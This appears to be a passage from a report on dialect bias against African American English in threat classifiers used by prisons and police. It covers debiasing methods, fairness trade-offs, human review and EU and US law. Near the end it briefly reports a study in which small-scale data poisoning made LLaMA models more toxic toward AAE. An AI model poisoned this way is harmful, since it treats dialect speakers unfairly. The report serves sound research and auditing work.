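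Neither method removes every clue. The weight on the dialect as a whole may be zero while "finna" keeps a positive weight, for instance because the people who wrote the threats were younger than the other dialect speakers and used the word more. Matching on age would help with that, but matching can't help when staff have already labelled innocent messages as threats.

### Labelling the message instead of the writer

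Labels taken from convictions describe people, so developers training a threat classifier need labels that describe the messages themselves, such as whether a message expresses an intention to hurt an identifiable person. Annotators should see the surrounding conversation but not the writer's criminal record, so that they don't label a harmless message a threat because of who sent it.

Sabadin and colleagues want classifiers to judge what a sender is doing. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that harmful acts stay recognisable across languages and dialects even though the words for them change.

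Even a clear definition leaves room for disagreement. Halevy and colleagues reviewed the 17 AAE tweets that their system had classified differently from the annotators, and judged that the annotators had been wrong about six. One of the six, which the annotators had called toxic, said that if you saw the writer smiling, the writer was either about to kill you or in a very bad state. The researchers thought it was about the writer's own mood, but accepted that someone else could read it as a threat.

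Annotators who know the dialect can make such judgements better, but they won't always label fewer messages as threats. The local experts in Chicago saw more aggression than the students did. Developers should therefore have several dialect speakers label each message independently and keep a record of their disagreements. This is expensive and improves only the labels. The sampling problem remains if the messages come mostly from people whom staff already suspected.

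### Modelling the mistakes

Developers who can't relabel everything can instead estimate how often the labels are wrong and correct for it. Let p be the true probability that a message is a threat, m the share of threats that staff miss, and f the share of innocent messages that they mislabel. The probability of a positive label is then

q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f).

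The same formula works for arrests. In the earlier example, 1.0% of dialect speakers and 0.5% of everyone else had a positive label, because police caught 50% of offenders in the first group and 25% in the second. No innocent person had a positive label, so f is zero. Dividing 1.0% by 0.5 and 0.5% by 0.25 gives 2% for both groups, and the weight of 0.7 on dialect disappears.

The correction is only as accurate as the assumed rates. If the developers assumed that police caught 40% of the other offenders, they would estimate an offending rate of 1.25% for that group, and a weight of about 0.5 would remain. Real rates are hard to find. In the FBI data on violent crime, they varied by offence and by city, and white offenders were often more likely to be arrested.

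The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally likely for every message in a group. Staff are more likely to misread "I'm finna kill him in 2K" than an AAE message about dinner. A single error rate for all AAE messages would therefore correct the score of the 2K message too little and the score of the dinner message too much.

### Automatic debiasing compared with relabelling

Relabelling costs money, so researchers have looked for ways to train a fair classifier on biased labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several of these methods with the language model RoBERTa on about 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections.

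One method, Learned-Mixin, trains two classifiers together. One receives only an estimate of a tweet's dialect, and the other receives the text. Because the first already accounts for whatever dialect can predict, training rewards the second less for relying on dialect. The developers discard the first classifier after training.

The other methods discard two-thirds of the tweets. AFLite removes those that very simple classifiers get right, since they are the most likely to contain a shortcut. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each tweet's label as training proceeds, and uses this to sort the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard sets. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each set.

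They compared all of this with changing the labels, assuming that a tweet and its SAE version deserve the same label. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, translate the AAE tweets labelled toxic into SAE. If a classifier judged the SAE version harmless, they changed the label of the original to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

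In the table, the false positive rate covers AAE tweets that annotators had called harmless. The last column uses a different set of tweets, from users who had stated their race. It shows the classifier's flagging rate for tweets by Black users minus its rate for tweets by white users, in percentage points.

| Training data or method | False positive rate, AAE | Black–white gap in flags |
|---|---|---|
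| All tweets, ordinary training | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Most of the automatic methods did little better than keeping a random third of the tweets. Training on the hard third reduced false positives on AAE but left the gap between Black and white users almost unchanged. Relabelling gave the best result on both measures, although it changed only 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets. The classifier's F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels contain the same kind of bias, so some of that fall may come from correct predictions counted as errors.

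The experiment probably overstates the benefit of relabelling. Because the procedure could only change labels from toxic to harmless, it was almost certain to reduce flags on AAE, and the researchers didn't test whether changing 954 labels at random would have worked as well. GPT-3 also changed more than dialect. In one tweet it replaced a phrase containing a swear word with "like", which could explain why the classifier rated the translation harmless. Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, warn against using it in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators. After relabelling, the false positive rate was still three-quarters of what it had been.

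They did not test reweighting, but note that it had "some effects" on racial bias when *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) applied it to a BERT classifier. They also tried debiasing on the smaller collection, but it failed because the way the tweets were collected had left so little harmless AAE.

### Training a network to hide dialect

The same shortage undermined an earlier attempt, *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, which used adversarial training, in which two parts of a network are trained toward opposite objectives. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an adversary uses them to predict whether it is in AAE.

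After a period of ordinary training, the method alternates between two steps. It trains the adversary to guess better, then adjusts the encoder and classifier to reduce

α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (error of the adversary's guess, measured against 0.5)

An output of 0.5 means the adversary can't distinguish the dialects, so the second term rewards the encoder for removing information about dialect. The researchers set α to 0.05. They found that a large value let the network overfit and a value near zero severely reduced its accuracy.

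On the larger collection, the share of harmless AAE tweets misclassified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the smaller collection, the false positive rate for the "offensive" label rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets in that collection toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. The researchers therefore doubt that this result is representative, but a training set with so few harmless AAE tweets also gives the network little to learn from.

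The network never completely hid dialect from the adversary, whose accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Further training made the toxicity classifier much worse.

### Concentrating on the worst-served group

Ordinary training reduces the average error, so it can neglect a small group. Imagine a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of 19,000 innocent SAE messages and 30% of 200 innocent AAE messages. Its average false positive rate is only 1.3%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group DRO that reduces the error of whichever group has the highest:

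minimise over θ: the maximum over g of L(θ, g)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L(θ, g) for its average training error on group g. Each group combines a label with a value of the feature that might mislead the classifier. For the prison, the groups would be innocent AAE messages, innocent SAE messages, AAE threats and SAE threats.

The researchers tested group DRO on pairs of sentences, where a model had to detect whether one contradicted the other and words such as "never" were a misleading clue. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%, but only when they stopped training early. With longer training, a large network can memorise its training examples until the error is close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO almost no error to reduce. Worst-group accuracy was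 then 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training.

Group DRO requires the dialect of every training message, but not of the messages the classifier later scans. It also assumes the threat labels are correct. If many of the AAE messages labeled as threats are really jokes, that group will be hard to classify, and the method will give it more weight in training, which pushes the classifier further toward labeling those jokes as threats.

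### Training on both versions of a message

Another approach is to put each message into the training data in both dialects with the same label. In the example with an odds ratio of 13.5, translating every message would give 1,000 threats and 1,000 innocent messages in each dialect, and the weight on dialect would fall to zero.

The developers have to translate in both directions. If they translated only the SAE messages into AAE, they would have 1,000 threats and 1,000 innocent messages in AAE, but still 400 threats and 900 innocent messages in SAE. The odds ratio would be 2.25, which leaves a weight of about 0.8.

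Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, built software that translates in one direction, from Standard American English (SAE) into 50 other varieties of English. It applies up to 189 rules based on linguists' descriptions, and uses each feature more often in dialects where it is more common. The rules change grammar but are meant to preserve meaning, so the original text's label should still be correct for the translation.

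The researchers tested it on answering questions about a passage. A RoBERTa model trained on the original questions had an F1 score of 81.8 on SAE questions and 76.6 on the same questions translated into urban AAE. Training on the translated questions instead nearly closed the gap, with scores of 81.6 and 81.1. Training on a mixture of features from many dialects gave scores of 80.6 and 80.0, so the broader coverage lowered the SAE score by 1.2 points compared with the original model.

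These figures may overstate the benefit for real AAE, because the same rules produced the training and test questions. On questions in Indian English that native speakers had corrected, training on translated text closed about two-thirds of the gap. The team did not make a corrected set for AAE, and only one of the 72 people who checked the translations was a speaker of urban AAE. The software also doesn't change vocabulary, so it wouldn't help a threat classifier recognize slang or friendly uses of the n-word.

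### A specialist classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues used dialect to choose between two classifiers, rather than hiding it. A general BERT classifier first checks every tweet. If it flags one that Blodgett's model rates as at least 60% likely to be AAE, a second classifier makes the final decision. The researchers first trained this second classifier to predict missing words in unlabeled AAE tweets, so that it would learn the dialect, and then trained it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity data.

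| Training data | False positive rate on AAE, BERT alone | With the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | 30.8% | 26.2% |
| Larger collection | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Four collections combined | 30.0% | 27.7% |

The improvements rest on very few tweets, although they look consistent. The test sets from the smaller and larger collections had 13 and 17 harmless AAE tweets, respectively. In each set, the specialist corrected less than one tweet on average over ten training runs. A system of this design can remove flags from AAE tweets but not add them, so some fall in false positives is also expected from the design.

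The trade-off was clearest when the researchers trained the system to find only hate speech. False positives on AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets it missed rose from 52% to 80%. In their toxicity test, the dialect model mistook two tweets attacking Black people for AAE, and the specialist model then classified them as non-toxic. In a prison, the same design could miss a threat against an AAE speaker.

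The team also tested MinDiff, which penalises a model when its scores are distributed differently for the two dialects. MinDiff was unstable, and the average F1 score on the four combined collections fell from 0.89 to 0.23.

### Erasing dialect from the numbers

Many classifiers work on an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to remove a chosen concept from embeddings after the language model has finished training. Applied to dialect, it would change the embeddings so that AAE and SAE messages have the same average. The paper proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient to stop every linear classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess would. (A linear classifier adds up weighted numbers, as logistic regression does.) The formula is

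r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is the embedding and μ the average embedding. W rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction linked to dialect, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all the linear edits that meet the condition, this one changes the embeddings least.

The method was tested on a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT embeddings of short biographies. Removing gender from the embeddings reduced the typical difference between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised the difference to 0.158. The guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, which can use more complicated patterns.

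A theorem from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, helps to explain why equal averages may not be enough. Suppose a threat classifier treats the dialects alike, with an average total of t for threats and i for innocent messages in both. If a share a of the AAE messages and a share s of the SAE messages are labelled as threats, the difference between the dialects' overall averages is

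(a − s)(t − i)

Erasure makes this difference zero. If a and s are unequal, the difference can be zero only if t equals i, in which case the classifier can't distinguish threats from innocent messages. A useful linear classifier must therefore treat the two dialects differently among threats, among innocent messages, or both.

In the unmatched example, 86% of the dialect messages and 31% of the others are labelled as threats. If threats score 4 points higher than innocent messages, lowering every dialect message's total by 2.2 would equalise the two groups' averages. That would protect innocent dialect speakers from being wrongly flagged, but it would also hide real threats in their dialect. If the developers matched their examples first, a and s would be equal and the conflict would disappear.

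He and colleagues also propose a version that equalises the averages separately within each label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost through ordinary erasure. They tested it only on images, and it also relies on correct labels.

### Why hiding dialect can't repair a wrong label

Suppose staff have labelled 100 AAE jokes about killing someone in a video game as threats. If the developers removed all dialect features from the training data, the data would still contain 100 jokes labelled "threat". The classifier could learn to flag the same jokes in SAE. The false positive rates for the two dialects would move closer together, but only because more SAE speakers would be wrongly accused. Training on both an AAE and an SAE version of each message has the same effect, because both versions carry the wrong label.

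Hiding dialect can also make a message harder to understand. Little is lost when a feature doesn't change the meaning, as when "she fun" stands for "she's fun". But habitual "be" shows how often something happens and "finna" shows when, so a classifier that can't use them may misread the message. A classifier also needs some idea of who is speaking to recognise a friendly use of a reclaimed slur.

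This makes dialect harder to remove than a name. Tripathi and colleagues replaced the names in some of their legal training questions with an "X" and removed the other identity terms without changing the questions' legal meaning, but grammar can't be removed this way. Some systems translate AAE into SAE before a model reads it, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that this erases the dialect without making the model any less biased against it. A bad translation can also introduce new mistakes, as it did in some of the matched tweets.

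### Recent work on language models

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same rating for traits such as intelligence and aggression. They used the model's own rating of the SAE version as the correct answer. This reduced the average difference in ratings on some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it was given both versions together. Instructing the model to be fair also helped in most cases but was less reliable, because results depended on the wording and varied between runs.

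A threat classifier trained this way would repeat its SAE mistakes on AAE. If it misses a polite threat in SAE, it will learn to miss the AAE version too.

Steering, which shifts a model's activations along the "dialect direction" described earlier, can reduce a classifier's bias as well as test for it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared steering with fine-tuning on six models. Steering raised the share of tweet pairs in which both tweets received the same sentiment label by 4 to 14 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by at most 5. After steering, that share was between 63% and 86%, depending on the model.

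The comparison is unfair to fine-tuning because the researchers had trained the models to continue a text in its own dialect, not to label sentiment. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can give both versions the same wrong label. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, steering changed the models' accuracy by no more than 2.5 points.

Fine-tuning can also worsen bias. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that adding small amounts of deliberately harmful text to the training data of LLaMA models made their replies to AAE significantly more toxic, while their replies to SAE changed comparatively little. The study tested what models write, not how they classify messages, but it gives developers a reason to repeat the audit for each dialect after every round of fine-tuning,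 even when they have added only a little new data.

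## Thresholds, human review and legal limits

Retraining can make a classifier fairer, but a prison that uses its scores still has to choose a threshold for flagging, decide who checks the flags, and limit what staff may do with them. Choosing a threshold is difficult partly because two reasonable ideas of fairness can conflict: that innocent people in every group should face the same chance of being flagged, and that a flag should be equally reliable for every group.

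### Why the error rates can't all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict in one equation. In it, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value (precision), FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true cases the classifier misses.

Suppose a group sends N messages. Of these, pN are threats, and the classifier flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. It also wrongly flags FPR(1 − p)N innocent messages. Since PPV is the share of flags that are right, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV:

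FPR(1 − p)N / [(1 − FNR)pN] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

N cancels, and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that 2% of Group A's messages and 1% of Group B's are threats. In both groups, the classifier misses 20% of the threats, and half of the messages it flags are threats.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent messages | 98,000 | 99,000 |
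| Threats flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Innocent messages flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an innocent message in Group A is twice as likely to be flagged. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 0.8% while keeping precision at 50%, the classifier would have to miss 60% of Group A's threats. If it had the same 0.8% rate but still missed only 20% of threats, its precision in Group A would have to be 67%, so a flag would be more reliable there than in Group B. Precision, false positive rate and miss rate can all match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the classifier never flags an innocent message.

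The equation came out of a dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score, which uses answers to a questionnaire, not a defendant's messages. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu et al., 2016) compared scores in Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

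Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. Chouldechova explains that both sets of figures could be correct because the base rates differed, with 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones counted as reoffenders. Giving both groups the same false positive rate and the same precision would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

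*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected precision but had little effect on the false positive rates at the centre of the dispute.

A more serious concern is that the base rates in the Broward data are rates of arrest. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught.

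Unequal arrest can create the conflict. In the earlier arrest example, both groups offended equally often, but the recorded base rates were 1% and 0.5%. If precision is 50% and the classifier misses 20% of cases in each group, the equation gives false positive rates of 0.8% and 0.4%. Because the true base rates are equal, the equation allows equal error rates too, but a developer relying on the recorded rates could defend the gap as mathematically unavoidable.

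### One threshold or one for each group

Developers can change the false positive rates without retraining by giving each group its own threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition for this called equalized odds:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For a threat classifier, Ŷ = 1 means that it flags the message, A is the writer's group, and Y is 1 for a threat and 0 for an innocent message. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates (y = 0) and equal recall (y = 1) across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the better outcome. These are the writers of innocent messages, so only the false positive rates have to match.

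To meet the weaker version, a developer needs a set of messages with known groups and correct labels. The developer calculates each group's false positive rate at every possible threshold, then picks the thresholds that give both groups the same rate, such as 1%. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because each group's threshold determines both its false positive rate and its recall, and there may be no pair of thresholds that equalizes both. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. For example, a prison might flag every message scoring above 0.6 and a random half of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6. If a random flag led staff to search someone's cell, the prison would find it hard to justify the search to that person.

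The main argument for separate thresholds is that innocent people shouldn't be flagged more often because a classifier is less accurate for their group. If a prison has to keep false positives equally low for everyone, a classifier that performs poorly on African American English (AAE) will miss more threats in AAE, which gives the prison a reason to improve it. Hardt and colleagues make this argument in general terms, writing that their condition shifts the burden of poor predictions to the decision maker.

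Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue instead that people who pose the same risk should usually be treated the same. They derive the threshold by weighing the benefits of acting against the harms. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime, whatever the person's group. When the distribution of risk differs between two groups, this rule produces different false positive rates even if every score is accurate.

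Suppose a prison equalises those rates by investigating Group A's messages when the chance of a threat is above 70% and Group B's when it is above 50%. It would ignore a Group A message with a 65% chance but investigate a Group B message with a 55% chance, so the person threatened in the first message would have less protection. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that violence mostly harms people in the offender's own community, so a lenient threshold for one group can hurt other members of that group. They accept exceptions, such as when detention does more social harm in one group than in another.

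Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument depends on the scores being accurate estimates of risk, which biased labels put in doubt. In the arrest example, the dialect added 0.69 to a message's total although its speakers offended no more than anyone else. A message in the dialect that scores 0.5 would have scored only 0.33 without that addition. A single threshold of 0.5 therefore flags people who speak the dialect on less evidence than other people. Raising the threshold for the dialect's speakers to 0.67 would restore the common standard that Corbett-Davies and Goel want.

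But if the 0.69 reflected a real difference in behaviour, the same adjustment would create a double standard. Error statistics alone can't show which is true. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics for scores, groups and outcomes. A separate threshold is therefore easiest to defend when carefully relabelled messages show that the classifier overestimates risk for one dialect. Using separate thresholds also requires software to identify the dialect of every incoming message, and a mistake can subject someone to the wrong threshold.

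### Do reviewers correct the software?

Many of the systems described so far have a person check flags before anyone acts, which can remove many mistakes. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, for example, dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts. But a reviewer may trust a score too much or reject it for bad reasons.

Experiments and field studies of human review have found both good and bad results. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline using a risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it displayed the wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

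In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an online experiment in which members of the public predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate it was. Using the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

The difference may be partly because the hotline staff were doing their usual job, with information about the call in front of them, while the online participants had no such experience. Neither study involved flagged messages or dialect, so they show only that human review can work and can fail.

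Reviewers' knowledge of AAE is likely to matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of innocent AAE messages and 1% of innocent messages in Standard American English (SAE). Suppose also that reviewers misread AAE, so they dismiss 50% of the wrong AAE flags and 80% of the wrong SAE flags. After review, 1% of innocent AAE messages and 0.2% of innocent SAE messages still lead to action. Review has lowered the rate for both groups but increased the ratio between them from two to five.

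The Philadelphia court reporters' errors suggest that such misreadings are a real danger. Sap's experiment with tweets gives some reason for hope. Annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive after they were told the dialect and given a short explanation of it. A prison could train its reviewers in the same way, or employ people who speak the dialect. It could also have reviewers judge each message before they see its score, so that the score can't influence their first reading.

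However, reviewers are sometimes right to agree with the software. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools predicted outcomes more accurately than professionals did. A good review process would therefore record when reviewers overrule the classifier and check later which was right.

### From a flag to a decision

The strongest protection against a false accusation is to require independent evidence before anyone questions, searches or arrests the person flagged. In Group A of this report's opening example, the classifier flagged 80 offenders and 999 innocent people, so a flagged person had a 7.4% chance of being an offender. If investigators then find a piece of evidence that is ten times as likely to exist for an offender as for an innocent person, the odds of guilt rise from 80 to 999 to 800 to 999, a 44% chance. A second piece of equal strength would raise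 it to 89%.

The calculation works only if the evidence is independent of the flag. A second classifier trained on the same arrest records may repeat the first one's mistake. A gang-database entry may rest on the same friendships and neighbourhood that influenced the person's speech. An officer's judgment of a message isn't independent either if the officer has already seen the word "threat" beside it. A purchase of a weapon or a credible report from the person threatened would be much better evidence.

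Reviewers also need the full text, including earlier messages and, for a phone call, the recording. The Tennessee girl's message looked very different when read after the teasing that had prompted it. In Chicago, some apparent denials of a killing were song lyrics. An extract that software selects for an alarming word is likely to leave out any context that makes the word harmless.

The person flagged should see the text too, because that person may be the only one who knows what it meant. The agency must therefore tell people when a flag contributed to a decision about them. Immediate notice could let someone destroy evidence or harm a witness, so the agency may have to delay it, but without any notice a prisoner's sister might never learn why police visited her. The agency should explain in the notice what the classifier flagged, what other evidence staff relied on and how to challenge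 the decision.

An appeal should go to someone who played no part in the original decision and can consult a fluent speaker of the dialect. A successful appeal should correct every record the flag produced. Otherwise a disproved accusation could remain in a gang database, or become a positive label when developers next train the classifier.

Finally, the agency should record what happened after each flag, including whether a reviewer dismissed it, what action staff took, and whether later evidence supported it. It should never count a flag as correct just because staff investigated it. The agency could then publish precision by dialect. If it also checked a random sample of unflagged messages, it could publish recall and the false positive rate as well. It could delete names from cleared cases and still keep these statistics.

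These safeguards take time, and a school that receives a message naming a time and place for an attack can't wait for an appeal. It can still start with the least harmful step that would help, such as asking a trained adult to speak to the pupil, and reserve arrest for cases with further evidence.

### The European Union

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate aspects of a person from personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: someone must supply or use an AI system, the system must assess a person's risk of committing an offence, and the assessment must rest solely on profiling or personality traits.

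Recital 42, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, says that people should be judged on their "actual behaviour". It requires human assessment and reasonable suspicion based on objective, verifiable facts, which is close to demanding independent evidence.

The word "solely" limits the ban's reach. The ban would probably apply if police ranked Twitter users by their risk of future violence using only hashtags, emojis and friends. It would probably not apply to a classifier that detects explicit threats, because that classifier examines something a person has already said. The ban could cover a tool like the one Securus describes, which looks for crimes that people are contemplating, if the tool relies on a general picture of the speaker rather than on specific statements.

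Systems not covered by the ban may still count as "high-risk". Authorities may use high-risk systems, but developers and users must meet requirements that include human oversight and measures to detect and correct bias. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, count prisons, probation services and prosecutors as law enforcement authorities, along with the police. The rules also cover companies acting on behalf of these authorities. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category.

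EU law doesn't govern jails in New York or courts in Uttar Pradesh, so the table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to similar uses within the EU.

| Use | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Police classifier that picks out suspected gang members | High-risk as profiling, and banned if it predicts offending solely from a profile |
| Lie detector based on a suspect's face or speech | High-risk |
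| Software that judges a witness's credibility from a transcript | High-risk if used in a criminal investigation or prosecution |
| COMPAS-style score in a criminal court | High-risk |
| Prison software that scores people's risk of offending | High-risk |
| Prison transcription and keyword search | Possibly outside, unless part of a system that profiles people |
| Software that predicts where crimes will happen | Outside the law enforcement category |
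| Grooming detection by a game company for its own moderators | Probably outside the law enforcement category |
| A school's search for threats in pupils' messages | Probably outside, because the Act's rule on monitoring students concerns tests |

Under the draft guidelines, transcribing or searching material doesn't in itself count as evaluating the reliability of evidence. But linked components count as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk, so a prison couldn't avoid the rules by buying the transcription program separately from the software that profiles callers.

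The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the high-risk uses in the table. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore install a biased classifier in 2027 and have more than two years to make it comply.

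The same regulation makes bias testing easier. The original Act gave developers of high-risk systems a limited right to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that right to organisations that use high-risk systems, with the same safeguards. A European prison could use this right to test a classifier it had bought, instead of depending on the supplier's figures.

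### The United States

US federal law has moved in the opposite direction on unintended bias. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, Justice Department regulations also barred recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, even if it was unintended.

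On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. It also directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect and without public comment.

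The final rule, *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025), states that the department will no longer pursue disparate-impact cases against recipients of its funding. Recipients can include police forces, prisons and sheriffs' offices, such as the one in Suffolk County that sought federal money for Verus. The Justice Department could still act against an agency that deliberately chose a classifier to target Black prisoners. But if an agency bought one that flagged innocent AAE messages twice as often because of careless labels, the gap alone would no longer be grounds for a case under these regulations.

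The department argues that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination, and that the old rules pushed recipients to consider race to avoid unequal outcomes. But disparate-impact law normally bars only unjustified differences, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. An agency could have defended a gap it had to accept to prevent violence, but would have found it much harder to defend one caused by staff who misread jokes. The department also says that recipients may not know about unintended disparities unless they investigate, which suggests that removing liability weakens their reason to look.

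The change matters less for private lawsuits, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals couldn't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection doesn't replace those regulations, because *Washington v. Davis* (1976) requires a discriminatory purpose as well as a racially unequal effect. However, Corbett-Davies and Goel name Illinois and California as states with broader disparate-impact laws, though whether those laws cover a particular classifier would depend on their terms.

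US law also restricts setting different thresholds by race as a remedy. Because such a policy explicitly uses race, a public agency would have to show that it served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to that interest. A threshold based on dialect doesn't mention race, but a court might treat dialect as a proxy for it. Correcting the labels and training reviewers in AAE would carry less legal risk, because neither requires the agency to treat people differently because of race.
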